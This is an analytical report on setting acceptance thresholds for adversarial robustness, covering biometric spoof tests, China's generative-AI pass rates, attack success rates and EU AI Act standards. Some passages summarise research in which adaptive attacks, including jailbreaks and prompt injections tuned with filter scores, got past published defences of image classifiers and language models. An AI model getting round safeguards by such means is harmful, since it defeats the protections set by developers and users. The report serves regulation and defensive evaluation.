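| 1 (formerly Convenience) | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | Go up to 24 hours; apps cannot use the reader |

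Google requires at least ten people and ten attempts per person. For faces, the fakes are printed photographs, photographs and videos on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. The tester first searches for the sensor's weakest point by moving the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees, bending the photograph, changing the light or smudging the lens. The counted attempts then use the position that unlocked the phone most reliably. This is a small physical version of an attack algorithm's search, and it makes the result more informative than attempts from an arbitrary position.

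Google and FIDO both use 7%, but they calculate the rate differently. If a reader can't capture a fake, FIDO counts a failed attack, while Google leaves the attempt out of the total. Suppose a tester presents a Level A fake 150 times, and the reader accepts it 10 times and fails to capture it 50 times. Under FIDO's rule, the rate is 10 out of 150, or 6.7%, which is a pass. Under Google's rule, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%, which is too high for Class 3 if the other Level A fakes do no better.

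The overall limit is also an average across types of fake, so a reader can pass even if an attacker could often fool it by choosing the most effective type. Suppose a manufacturer tests six types equally often, three at each level. If one Level B mask works 40% of the time and the other five types never work, the overall rate is 6.7% and the Level B rate is 13.3%. The reader meets all the compulsory Class 3 limits, although Google strongly recommends that no single type exceed 7%. FIDO avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each type.

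SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security* reports that Google added the spoof acceptance rate in Android 8.1 because the older error rates did not account for an active attacker. For the next version, Android P, Google set 7% as the threshold between weak and strong readers, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*. Critics in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* thought this too lax and proposed a figure nearer 1% for the top class, which is what iBeta allowed in its Level 2 test.

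A measured rate of 7% is also fairly imprecise. With the margin of error Google recommends, 5 percentage points, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. According to Google's table, even this margin requires 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of testing with ten people, far more than the compulsory minimum.

### China's pass rates for generated content

China's limits cover a much broader task. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually known as TC260-003, come from SAC/TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. They list 31 risks, from inciting separatism to age discrimination and disclosure of trade secrets. The provider writes a bank of questions covering all 31, with a recommended minimum of 2,000 questions, and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed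 risks. The provider must reach this figure in three separate checks, one by human reviewers, one by keyword search and one by a classification model.

Two further question banks test refusals, each with a recommended minimum of 500 questions. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Like FIDO's limit on rejecting rightful owners, the 5% limit prevents a system from passing by refusing everything.

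The current version is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps all these figures. The 90% is a requirement in the main text, but the question bank sizes and the two refusal rates are now in an appendix "for reference". The keyword search and the classification model are now alternatives within one technical check.

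Few of the test questions need to be adversarial. They concern prohibited subjects, and some may openly invite a prohibited answer, but neither document requires the tester to disguise a request or reword it until the model answers it, as an attacker would. GB/T 45654-2025 does describe a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", which would fit the definition of adversarial examples. But it suggests the bank only as one possible way to improve the model during training and retest it, and sets no pass rate. The standard mentions adversarial attacks by name only where it requires providers to monitor inputs. An assessor checks this by reading documents and logs, much as a FIDO laboratory does for injection attacks.

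Whether a model reaches the 90% pass mark therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions. A provider with an easy question bank could reach 99% with a model that would score 70% on a harder one. TC260-003 lets the provider assess its own service, and three responsible people must then sign the report.

The figures matter because of China's registration procedure. Under TC260-003, providers submit their assessment report when they register a service, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the document as the yardstick for the security assessment in the government's interim rules on generative AI. Missing a figure does not automatically lead to rejection under TC260-003. The provider explains the failure and how it plans to correct it, and the overall result becomes "partially met". *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of Chinese standards,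 lists the document's successor as a recommended standard, so the successor's force also comes mainly from how the authorities use it.

### An attack success rate without a known limit

The *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (AI-STR-02), published by the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) in 2024, looks like a closer match for adversarial robustness. It sorts attacks on language models into four classes. According to a WDTA summary, these are random, blind-box, black-box and white-box attacks, and the key metrics are the attack success rate and the rate at which the model declines to answer. The summary's examples of attacks include instruction hijacking and disguised prompts.

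It is unconfirmed whether the method grades systems by attack success rate. BestHub's *WDTA Releases International Standards for Generative AI and Large Language Model Safety*, a reposted announcement, mentions "capability grading" but gives no boundaries between the grades. Even if the boundaries are numerical, the document has limited standing. The Chinese company Ant Group led the work, and the academy released it at a United Nations meeting on science and technology, which does not amount to adoption by the United Nations. The title page calls it a "WDTA norm". These descriptions do not suggest that any regulator or marketplace requires a particular result, so for now the document is a method for measuring attacks and a weak counterexample.

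### The conditions behind the numbers

| Scheme | Narrow task | Attacks known in advance | Outside laboratory | Control over admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO | Yes, accept or reject | Mostly; four of 14 types are tailored to the product | Yes, accredited by FIDO | Yes, over its own certificate |
| Android | Yes, accept or reject | Yes | Yes, according to Biometric Update | Yes, over compatibility with Android |
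| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | No | Risks are listed, but the provider writes the questions | Optional in TC260-003 | Yes, through registration |
| WDTA | No | Four classes of attack | Unconfirmed | None known |

The entry on outside laboratories for Android comes from Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*.

China's case suggests that the power to decide which products are admitted can be enough to produce a pass mark, even when the task is open-ended and no laboratory has to do the testing. The other conditions mostly determine whether two products that meet the pass mark have passed comparable tests. FIDO's secretariat approves the choice of fakes and checks that different laboratories use roughly equivalent ones, whereas two Chinese providers can reach 90% on quite different questions.

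A road-sign classifier has a narrow task. It chooses from a short list of signs, and a tester can easily tell when it is wrong. Reading a Stop sign as a speed limit is worse than confusing two similar speed limits, so a regulator might want a separate pass mark for each kind of error.

Many governments already decide which cars may go on sale, so they would also have the authority to make a robustness limit a condition of sale. A committee writing a general robustness standard has a harder job, because a single figure would have to suit medical software and recruitment tools as well as cars.

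Laboratories could do the testing, but it would take longer. FIDO's 2,100 attacks take at most about 17 hours at 30 seconds each, while 2,100 drives past a sign would take 175 hours at five minutes each.

The catalogue of attacks is harder to copy. A laboratory can use the same recipe for a gelatine finger on many readers, but an attacker computes a sticker's pattern for a particular model. The stickers Wang and colleagues prepared on public models had little effect on commercial cars, so a fixed set of printed stickers would make most cars look robust. The catalogue would have to specify a procedure, such as an attack algorithm with a stated budget and number of queries, which the laboratory runs against each classifier. FIDO does something similar on a small scale. It requires four of the eight Level B types to suit the product's technology, and says the laboratory would need access to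 the product for this.

The biometric limits also rely on a cap on attempts, whereas nothing caps the number of cars that pass a road sign. FIDO allows selfie software at most five verification attempts. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of being accepted, an attacker would have about a 30% chance of getting through within those five. If 1,000 cars a day passed a stickered sign and each had a 7% chance of misreading it, about 70 would misread it every day.

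Even a good catalogue covers only the attacks its writers know and choose to include. FIDO added deepfake videos in August 2023. Google's face test leaves out attacks that don't imitate the owner's face, such as patterns of light, though Android intends to include them if research shows they work. Vendors can also prepare for the listed attacks, because FIDO's laboratories give them the recipes well before the test. A car maker with a list of stickers could train its classifier on those stickers and pass, while the classifier remained vulnerable to a new pattern or to light projected onto the sign.

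## Why a measured attack success rate is hard to turn into a limit

Suppose a regulator wanted a robustness pass mark for road-sign classifiers, and a laboratory reported that its attack succeeded on 10% of the test images. The regulator would have trouble turning that figure into a limit because it depends on how good the attack was, which changes to the sign the laboratory tried, and what it counted as an attempt. The developer may also have reached 10% by accepting more errors on unaltered signs.

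### A weak attack makes a weak model look strong

Most attack algorithms for images use the gradient, which shows how the network's error would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Some defences make the gradient useless, for example by rounding the pixel values or adding randomness. The algorithm then finds few errors, although a better search would find many. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the budgets that the developers had set.

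Developers tested more carefully after that. By 2020 nearly all of them tried an adaptive attack on their own defence, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and still circumvented every one.

The table gives six examples from the two papers. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the images and budgets differ. Adversarial training, in the first row, means training a network on adversarial examples that an attack algorithm generates during training.

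| Defence | Re-examined by | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser pixel values plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| "Cleaning" the image with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Several networks that together spell out a code for each class | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Under 5% |
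| Several networks trained to differ from each other | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the image with other images | Tramèr and colleagues | About 57% | 43.9% |

The 48.4% accuracy claimed for the defence was too high because its developers had stopped their attacks after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the same network's accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times for each image reduced it to 7%, and a different type of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to 0%. If the minimum accuracy had been 40%, the network would have passed the developers' test and failed all the others.

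Some claims survived, including the figures for adversarial training, which Athalye and colleagues could not refute. It still gave 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly the customary perturbation budget. But nobody could have told from the reported numbers that this claim was sound, since 47% looked worse than the 80% in the table's first row.

Something similar happened with language models in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer prohibits. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that rely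 on careful wording of the prompt, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The second figure in effect counts a whole search as one attempt, rather than a single prompt. Against a third defence, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The paper warns against ranking the defences by these figures, because it followed each defence's own test procedure where possible.

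A regulator could reply that the attack itself can be tested. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a faulty attack. One is that it sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the image without limit. An assessor can ask for this check without being able to invent an attack. It would have exposed a faulty attack on at least one of the 13 defences. The paper on the code-based defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could move by half the brightness range. An attacker with that budget can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier choosing among ten classes could score 40% against a working attack.

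Attacks on image classifiers have also become more consistent. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with the best result from a large pool of attacks, using an index on which 100 means matching that best result at every budget. When the change to each pixel was limited, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7 on the 13 defences they had set aside for testing. Two competent laboratories should therefore get similar figures for a familiar kind of defended classifier.

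That reply is good for familiar defences but weaker for new ones, because the pool contains only known attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences they studied. Automated testing is further behind for language models. On a subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Whether a language model met a pass mark would therefore depend heavily on the people the laboratory hired to attack it.

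### The customary budget describes a benchmark

The customary budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale that digital images usually use. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls this setting the most commonly reported part of RobustBench, and that popularity is the main reason to use it. The usual budget for ImageNet, a benchmark with larger photographs, is 4/255, but the smaller budget does not reflect a weaker attacker.

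The leading networks on CIFAR-10 scored around 60% when that paper appeared. Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 74% for their network in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first on the leaderboard. A regulator who required 95% at this budget would exclude even that network.

It is unclear whether a regulator should be concerned about a model's score against small pixel changes. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers are not confined to such changes. To shift every pixel of a road-sign image by eight steps, an attacker would have to get between the camera and the classifier, and could then replace the whole image. Someone with stickers can turn a red pixel white, which an eight-step shift can't do, but can't alter the sky behind the sign. A score of 74% against eight-step shifts therefore gives little information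 about how the model would perform against stickers.

Adversarial training against one kind of input change doesn't help much against another. Athalye and colleagues noted this limitation in 2018, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists it among the method's weaknesses. According to Scionis and colleagues, the available benchmarks do not cover robustness to sparse changes, which alter only a few pixels.

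The convention does let researchers compare hundreds of networks on the same terms, and for some products it resembles a real attack. A person who uploads a picture to an online service controls every pixel, and may want a change that a human moderator won't notice. For a road sign, the budget should be based on the physical attack, as with the patch covering 2.4% of the image that Saxena and colleagues used. Scionis and colleagues propose that testers report the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, which would at least let a regulator see how quickly the classifier deteriorates before choosing a budget.

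The attacker's budget also has an upper limit, because a large enough change to the input changes the right answer. One of the 13 defences had a claimed accuracy of more than 75% on handwritten digits when the attacker could alter 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that altering 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. A high score beyond that point would mean that the network classifies digits differently from human readers.

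Certified robustness removes the dependence on the attack but not on the budget, and the certificates available today often cover only small changes. A common method is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get this label, and p is more than one half, no change smaller than

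R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by the customary budget of 8/255 gives a total change of length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so the noise would need a standard deviation σ of about 0.75 for the certificate to cover that change. Noise that strong, three quarters of the brightness range, would obscure most pictures. With σ at 0.25, the certificate covers changes of length up to 0.58.

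This fits the assessment in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that certified changes are typically smaller than those a person would fail to notice. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to label many copies of every image. Certificates can cover larger changes when the permitted change has a simple shape. Saxena and colleagues could certify 60% of their road-sign images against a patch, however strongly it altered the pixels beneath it. A regulator could therefore consider a certified limit for stickers before one for changes to the whole image.

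### Robustness can cost ordinary accuracy

Defended networks tend to make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every defended network was less accurate on unaltered images than its ordinary counterpart. Where the designs matched directly, the loss was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points. On 10,000 unaltered road signs, a similar loss would mean 480 to 780 extra misreadings.

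A limit on robustness is therefore partly a limit on accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places deliberate attacks under the cybersecurity requirement and accidental disturbances under the robustness requirement. It also points out that the Act does not clarify what role accuracy plays in measuring either. A provider who gives up six points of accuracy for better resistance to attacks cannot tell from the Act whether that trade-off is acceptable.

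Whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary classifier reads 99% of untouched signs correctly and none of the attacked ones, while a hardened classifier reads 93% and 64%. Let q be the share of signs that somebody has attacked. The two make equally many errors when

(1 − q) × 6 = q × 64

which gives q = 6/70, or about 8.6%. If fewer signs than that carry an adversarial sticker, the hardened classifier makes more mistakes overall. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is too generous to the ordinary classifier. An attacker can choose the junction where a missed Stop sign does the most damage. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm on average, the break-even point drops to about 0.09%, or roughly one sign in 1,100. The regulator would need an estimate of both quantities, and neither comes out of a robustness test.

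The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be a general law. When *VanillaBench* limits the ℓ2 length of the change to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, some defended networks match or exceed the ordinary reference in accuracy. Tamponi and colleagues cite work showing that some network designs reduce the trade-off more than others. People also read stickered signs without difficulty, so good accuracy and robustness to stickers can exist together. The evidence supports the narrower claim that current training methods reduce accuracy at the customary per-pixel budget. A regulator who built today's loss of accuracy into a permanent rule could remove developers' need to improve.

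A similar conflict affects the filters that screen language model inputs. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, many of the injections that got past the filters looked like routine office instructions. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate messages.

A minimum for robust accuracy doesn't prevent accuracy on untouched signs from falling from 99% to 93%. A regulator who wants to prevent that drop needs to set a separate minimum for clean accuracy, and the laboratory has to measure both accuracies on the same version of the network. Otherwise a developer could submit a hardened version for one test and an ordinary version for the other.

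### One attempt and a hundred attempts

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time sounds like a small problem. If an attacker can try n times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Keeping that chance down to 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. A limit on the rate per attempt therefore barely constrains the attacker's overall chance of success unless it also specifies the number of attempts.

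Low rates are also expensive to demonstrate. Suppose that a laboratory makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, the laboratory needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time takes 299 attempts without a success, or 473 if one succeeds. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995 without a success. For any small rate p, the number of attempts without a success is close to 3/p. If each attempt is a five-minute drive past a sign, 299 drives take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. Demonstrating the 0.05% rate from the previous paragraph would take more than 5,800 drives.

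Both formulas assume independent attempts, but many classifiers give the same answer every time they see the same image, so repeating an attack isn't an independent attempt. Suppose that 1% of all possible stickers always fool such a classifier and the rest never do. An attacker who tries 100 random stickers has a 63% chance of finding one that works, but an attacker who picks one random sticker and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance. Likewise, a laboratory that tests one harmless sticker 299 times learns nothing more after the first test.

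The other problem is that attackers can learn about the defence from each failure, especially if the system returns a confidence score. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 10% if the chance stayed at 1%. Nasr and colleagues fed the scores from language-model filters back into their search, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

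Attackers' ability to learn also undermines the zero-failure calculation. A laboratory could run 299 known prompt injections against a model, see none succeed, and correctly conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of injections from the same collection would work. But a real attacker has no reason to use only injections from that collection.

Randomness inside the classifier also complicates the measurement. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined made random choices while classifying, and misread unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker only had to submit the same image until the system got it wrong. If each submission is independent, the probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 40% to 65%. A tester who wants to exclude these chance errors can require the attack to work repeatedly. For another randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues measured an accuracy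 of 0% by the ordinary count, but up to nearly 10% when they counted an attack only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Which count is appropriate depends on whether the attacker gets one try or many.

The best solution is probably to count a whole attack campaign as one attempt. The laboratory picks a test image at random, gives the attacker a fixed number of queries to learn from, and records whether the attacker succeeded. Queries within a campaign can then depend on each other, because only the images need to be independent. Robust accuracy is already measured this way. One automatic attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, so the same search counts as either one attempt or 256,000, depending on the counting method.

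A digital test of a road-sign classifier with 299 campaigns of 10,000 queries each requires about three million queries, which a computer can run unattended. For a language model test that needs human attackers, 299 campaigns would be a major project. Even with 299 campaigns, the 95% confidence covers only the choice of images, not the quality of the attack.

An operator can also limit the number of attempts, as the biometric schemes do. An online service can block an account after repeated suspicious requests, but the attacker may open another.

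### What a named attack suite can establish

A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by naming the attack in the rule, for example "at least 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255". AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with preset settings, so the laboratory has few choices.

A failure is conclusive for the tested images. Once the suite finds a permitted change that causes an error, anyone can check it, and a stronger attack can only find more errors. Scionis and colleagues use this property in their suites, where a laboratory can start with 4,000 queries and extend the same run to 12,000 without raising the measured accuracy. If a classifier already fails at 4,000 queries, the laboratory can skip the extension.

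The suite also makes repeated measurements comparable. A developer can run it before and after a software update and see that robust accuracy has dropped from 72% to 65%, even if the true figure is unknown. That would suit the duty in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 to keep testing a network after release. The test details need to stay fixed, because *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness results are particularly sensitive to how a tester configures and implements the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the usual test images and left out one of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a point above those on RobustBench. That difference is enough to turn a fail into a pass, so the rule would also have to specify the version of the suite and the test images.

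A pass establishes much less. It shows that the classifier withstands these four attacks, and so probably an attacker who downloads the same tools and doesn't modify them. That can be useful, and Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about language-model filters, which block some unsophisticated attacks even though an adaptive attacker gets through. But they also warn against treating an automatic attack as a target for defences, and a legal limit would make it one. Developers would have a reason to find defences that confuse the four attacks, as many defences did in 2018, mostly by accident. A sensible rule could reject any classifier that fails the suite, but require an adaptive attack by an outside team before accepting one that passes.

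## Who sets the acceptance criterion

In the European Union, the AI Act sets a general requirement, and the Commission has asked standards bodies to supply the detail. The draft standard on risk management leaves the provider to choose the acceptance threshold. For some systems, an outside assessor then examines that choice. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, learns the result from the instructions for use.

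### What the AI Act itself requires

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but gives no figure. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but someone still has to decide what score on a benchmark is good enough. RobustBench, for example, ranks hundreds of networks but sets no minimum score for use in a product.

How demanding "appropriate" is depends partly on the cause of the error. According to Nolte and colleagues, a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors and faults, but only "resilient" against deliberate attacks. They infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, since a provider has less control over strangers than over its own product. If they are right, a provider would have to do more about fog on a camera lens than about a sticker that an attacker places to cause the same misreading.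 The difference in wording is slim evidence for this distinction, and no court has ruled on it, because these provisions do not apply yet.

The level also depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must revise it regularly. CEN's draft risk-management standard, prEN 18228 (May 2026), defines "state of the art" as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. A provider could therefore use a defence much weaker than the best published one and still meet the state of the art.

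Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to an acceptance criterion. It requires that residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider of a high-risk system who runs the attacks first and then decides whether the result is good enough would therefore breach the Act, whatever the standards eventually require. A provider could still meet the timing rule by setting an undemanding threshold in advance, and an authority would then have to argue that the threshold did not suit the intended purpose.

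*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, confirms that a system can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, which cover attacks, by meeting certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act. That act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, "based on the risks".

In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on what the standards should contain. It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or a way of measuring robustness for every system. It asks for requirements that make the provider's chosen accuracy metrics and thresholds "demonstrably appropriate", with explicit criteria for choosing between the options. The brief gives its authors'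 views and doesn't bind the committee, but the drafts also leave the choice to the provider and set requirements for how it is made.

### What the draft prEN 18228 leaves to the provider

According to its scope, the draft standard prEN 18228 "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so each provider must set its own objective criteria for accepting risks. CEN has submitted the draft to public enquiry and plans to publish the standard on 30 March 2027.

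About four of those pages deal with the criteria, and only their headings are freely available. One clause, under management responsibilities, covers a policy for establishing the criteria. Others cover general requirements for the criteria, a process for setting and updating them for residual risk, and a separate process for the overall residual risk. Later clauses cover testing and the evaluation of residual risks, both individually and overall. An annex of about one page describes "objective evidence" for the criteria, but it is informative, so it adds no requirements.

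The headings suggest the following sequence for, say, a company whose roadside camera system detects stopped vehicles in a tunnel and closes the lane. Top management would adopt a policy, perhaps that an attack must not make the tunnel more dangerous than it was without the cameras. Engineers would turn the policy into criteria, including a maximum success rate for printed patterns that hide a vehicle from the camera. They would then write a test plan, run the attacks, compare the result with the criterion, and add up all the remaining risks.

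The last step can change the decision. Suppose the company has accepted five independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance that at least one will cause a serious accident in a given year is about 1 in 200, and the company needs a criterion for that figure too.

The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is awkward to apply when the harm is caused by an attacker. Two providers of such a system might both decide to accept one successful attack a year. The first expects 10 attempts a year and can tolerate an attack success rate of 10%. The second expects 1,000 attempts and can tolerate 0.1%. Neither has data on how often people will attack tunnel cameras, so the hundredfold difference between their thresholds comes from guesses.

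The draft defines acceptable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which makes the provider's task harder still. The provider has to estimate how much risk society would accept, rather than simply state how much it is willing to impose, and then prove that its system stays below that level. A note to one of the definitions describes consultation with affected people as a useful way to take different views into account when setting the criteria. Such a note can't create a duty to consult, although one of the clauses might.

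A frequency may be the wrong kind of criterion for fundamental rights. The draft counts an interference with a right as harm even if the person suffers no detriment, and it recognises some rights as absolute, which nobody may limit under any circumstances. If an attack on a face recognition system exposed somebody to a violation of an absolute right, it is hard to see what rate a provider could defend as tolerable. An informative annex includes about three pages on acceptability criteria for interferences with rights.

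### Where the medical-device model fits and where it doesn't

The scope sentence in prEN 18228 has long appeared in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". Under ISO 14971, top management sets a policy for acceptable risk, and the manufacturer derives criteria from it and records them in the risk management plan. The plan must include criteria for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. That provision would suit attacks well, because a provider could base its criterion on severity and the difficulty of the attack, without inventing a number of attempts per year.

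Medical device manufacturers seldom have to choose every limit themselves, because other standards supply many of them. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, allows at most 10 microamperes of current to leak in normal use through a part suitable for direct contact with the heart. A manufacturer that meets such a limit may presume that the residual risk is acceptable unless there is evidence to the contrary. No standard sets a comparable limit for attacks that use stickers or altered pixels, so an AI provider that borrows the method of ISO 14971 still lacks many of the limits that the method relies on.

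The two fields also differ in who bears the risk. When a manufacturer can't practicably reduce a residual risk to an acceptable level, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh it against the device's medical benefits. The patient usually receives the benefit and bears the risk. With a tunnel camera or a face recognition system, the operator may get most of the benefit while passers-by bear the risk. The contents list of the draft prEN 18228 has no heading for benefit-risk analysis. The omission may be deliberate, although the text could cover the subject under another heading.

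### Which systems an outsider must assess, and from when

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them because, according to the Official Journal of the European Union, standards were late and national authorities were established late. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, law enforcement and road traffic management. For AI in products already covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

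Fewer "high-risk" AI systems undergo outside assessment than readers might expect from the label. Notified bodies, which are organisations designated by member states, carry out these assessments.

| Example | Place in the Act | Who assesses it before sale | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel camera system that closes a lane | Annex III, road traffic | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
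| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | Annex III, biometrics | A notified body, unless the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that controls an insulin pump | Annex I, Section A | Whoever medical-device law requires, normally a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Road-sign classifier in a car | Annex I, Section B | The vehicle approval authority, under vehicle law | Not directly |

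The last row covers the example used so far, a road-sign classifier in a car. Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to it directly, because Section B leaves such products to their own legislation. According to the amendment, those laws will in due course incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. A robustness threshold for cars would therefore come from the body that writes vehicle regulations, which already sets numerical limits for brakes and lights. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B and requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

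Older systems can remain exempt for much longer. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 extends this to AI if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No manufacturer can meet that condition until a standard or specification covers robustness. Once one does, some manufacturers will be able to do without an outside assessor. If the standard doesn't set an acceptance threshold, the same company will choose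 the threshold, test its product against it and declare that the product passed.

### What an assessor can challenge

Annex VII of the Act allows the notified body examining the insulin pump's software to demand further tests, and to run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it. As a last resort, and after a reasoned request, it can also obtain access to the trained model and its parameters. An assessor with that access could carry out a white-box adaptive attack, which would be a far better check than rerunning the provider's scripts.

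The assessor is in a weaker position on the threshold itself. Suppose the provider accepts a 10% attack success rate. The assessor can ask whether management set the figure before the test, whether it follows from the company's policy, and whether the reasoning is coherent. It can object that 10% of attacks would cause dangerous doses, or that comparable products do much better, which would put the figure below the state of the art. It can also reject a metric that makes the product look better than it is. But it has no published figure to compare with the provider's, so an assessor who would have preferred 5% needs to show that 10% is indefensible, not just that it is worse.

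A harmonised standard would strengthen the provider's position. If the provider followed a cited standard in choosing its criteria, it would benefit from the presumption of conformity, and the assessor would have to explain why the system doesn't conform. National market surveillance authorities could still challenge the chosen value after the system goes on sale. Article 82 lets them require measures even against a system that complies with the Act if it presents a risk, but by then people are already exposed to that risk.

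The Act regulates whole systems, while research on adversarial examples mostly measures models. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring assessors to assess each component and then judge the whole system. An insulin pump with a hard limit on the dose, for example, could tolerate a less robust model than a pump without one. Assessors should therefore be wary of comparing the robust accuracy of two models when the systems around them differ.

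Deployers can challenge the value through procurement. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with known circumstances that could affect them. A road authority buying tunnel cameras can compare these statements and could write a minimum into its tender. A large buyer can legally specify the attacker, the permitted changes and the pass mark in a contract, but a small clinic lacks the expertise and bargaining power to do so.

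A deployer can also have to choose the value. The Act treats a deployer as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then tell the deployer about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

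### If the Commission set the value

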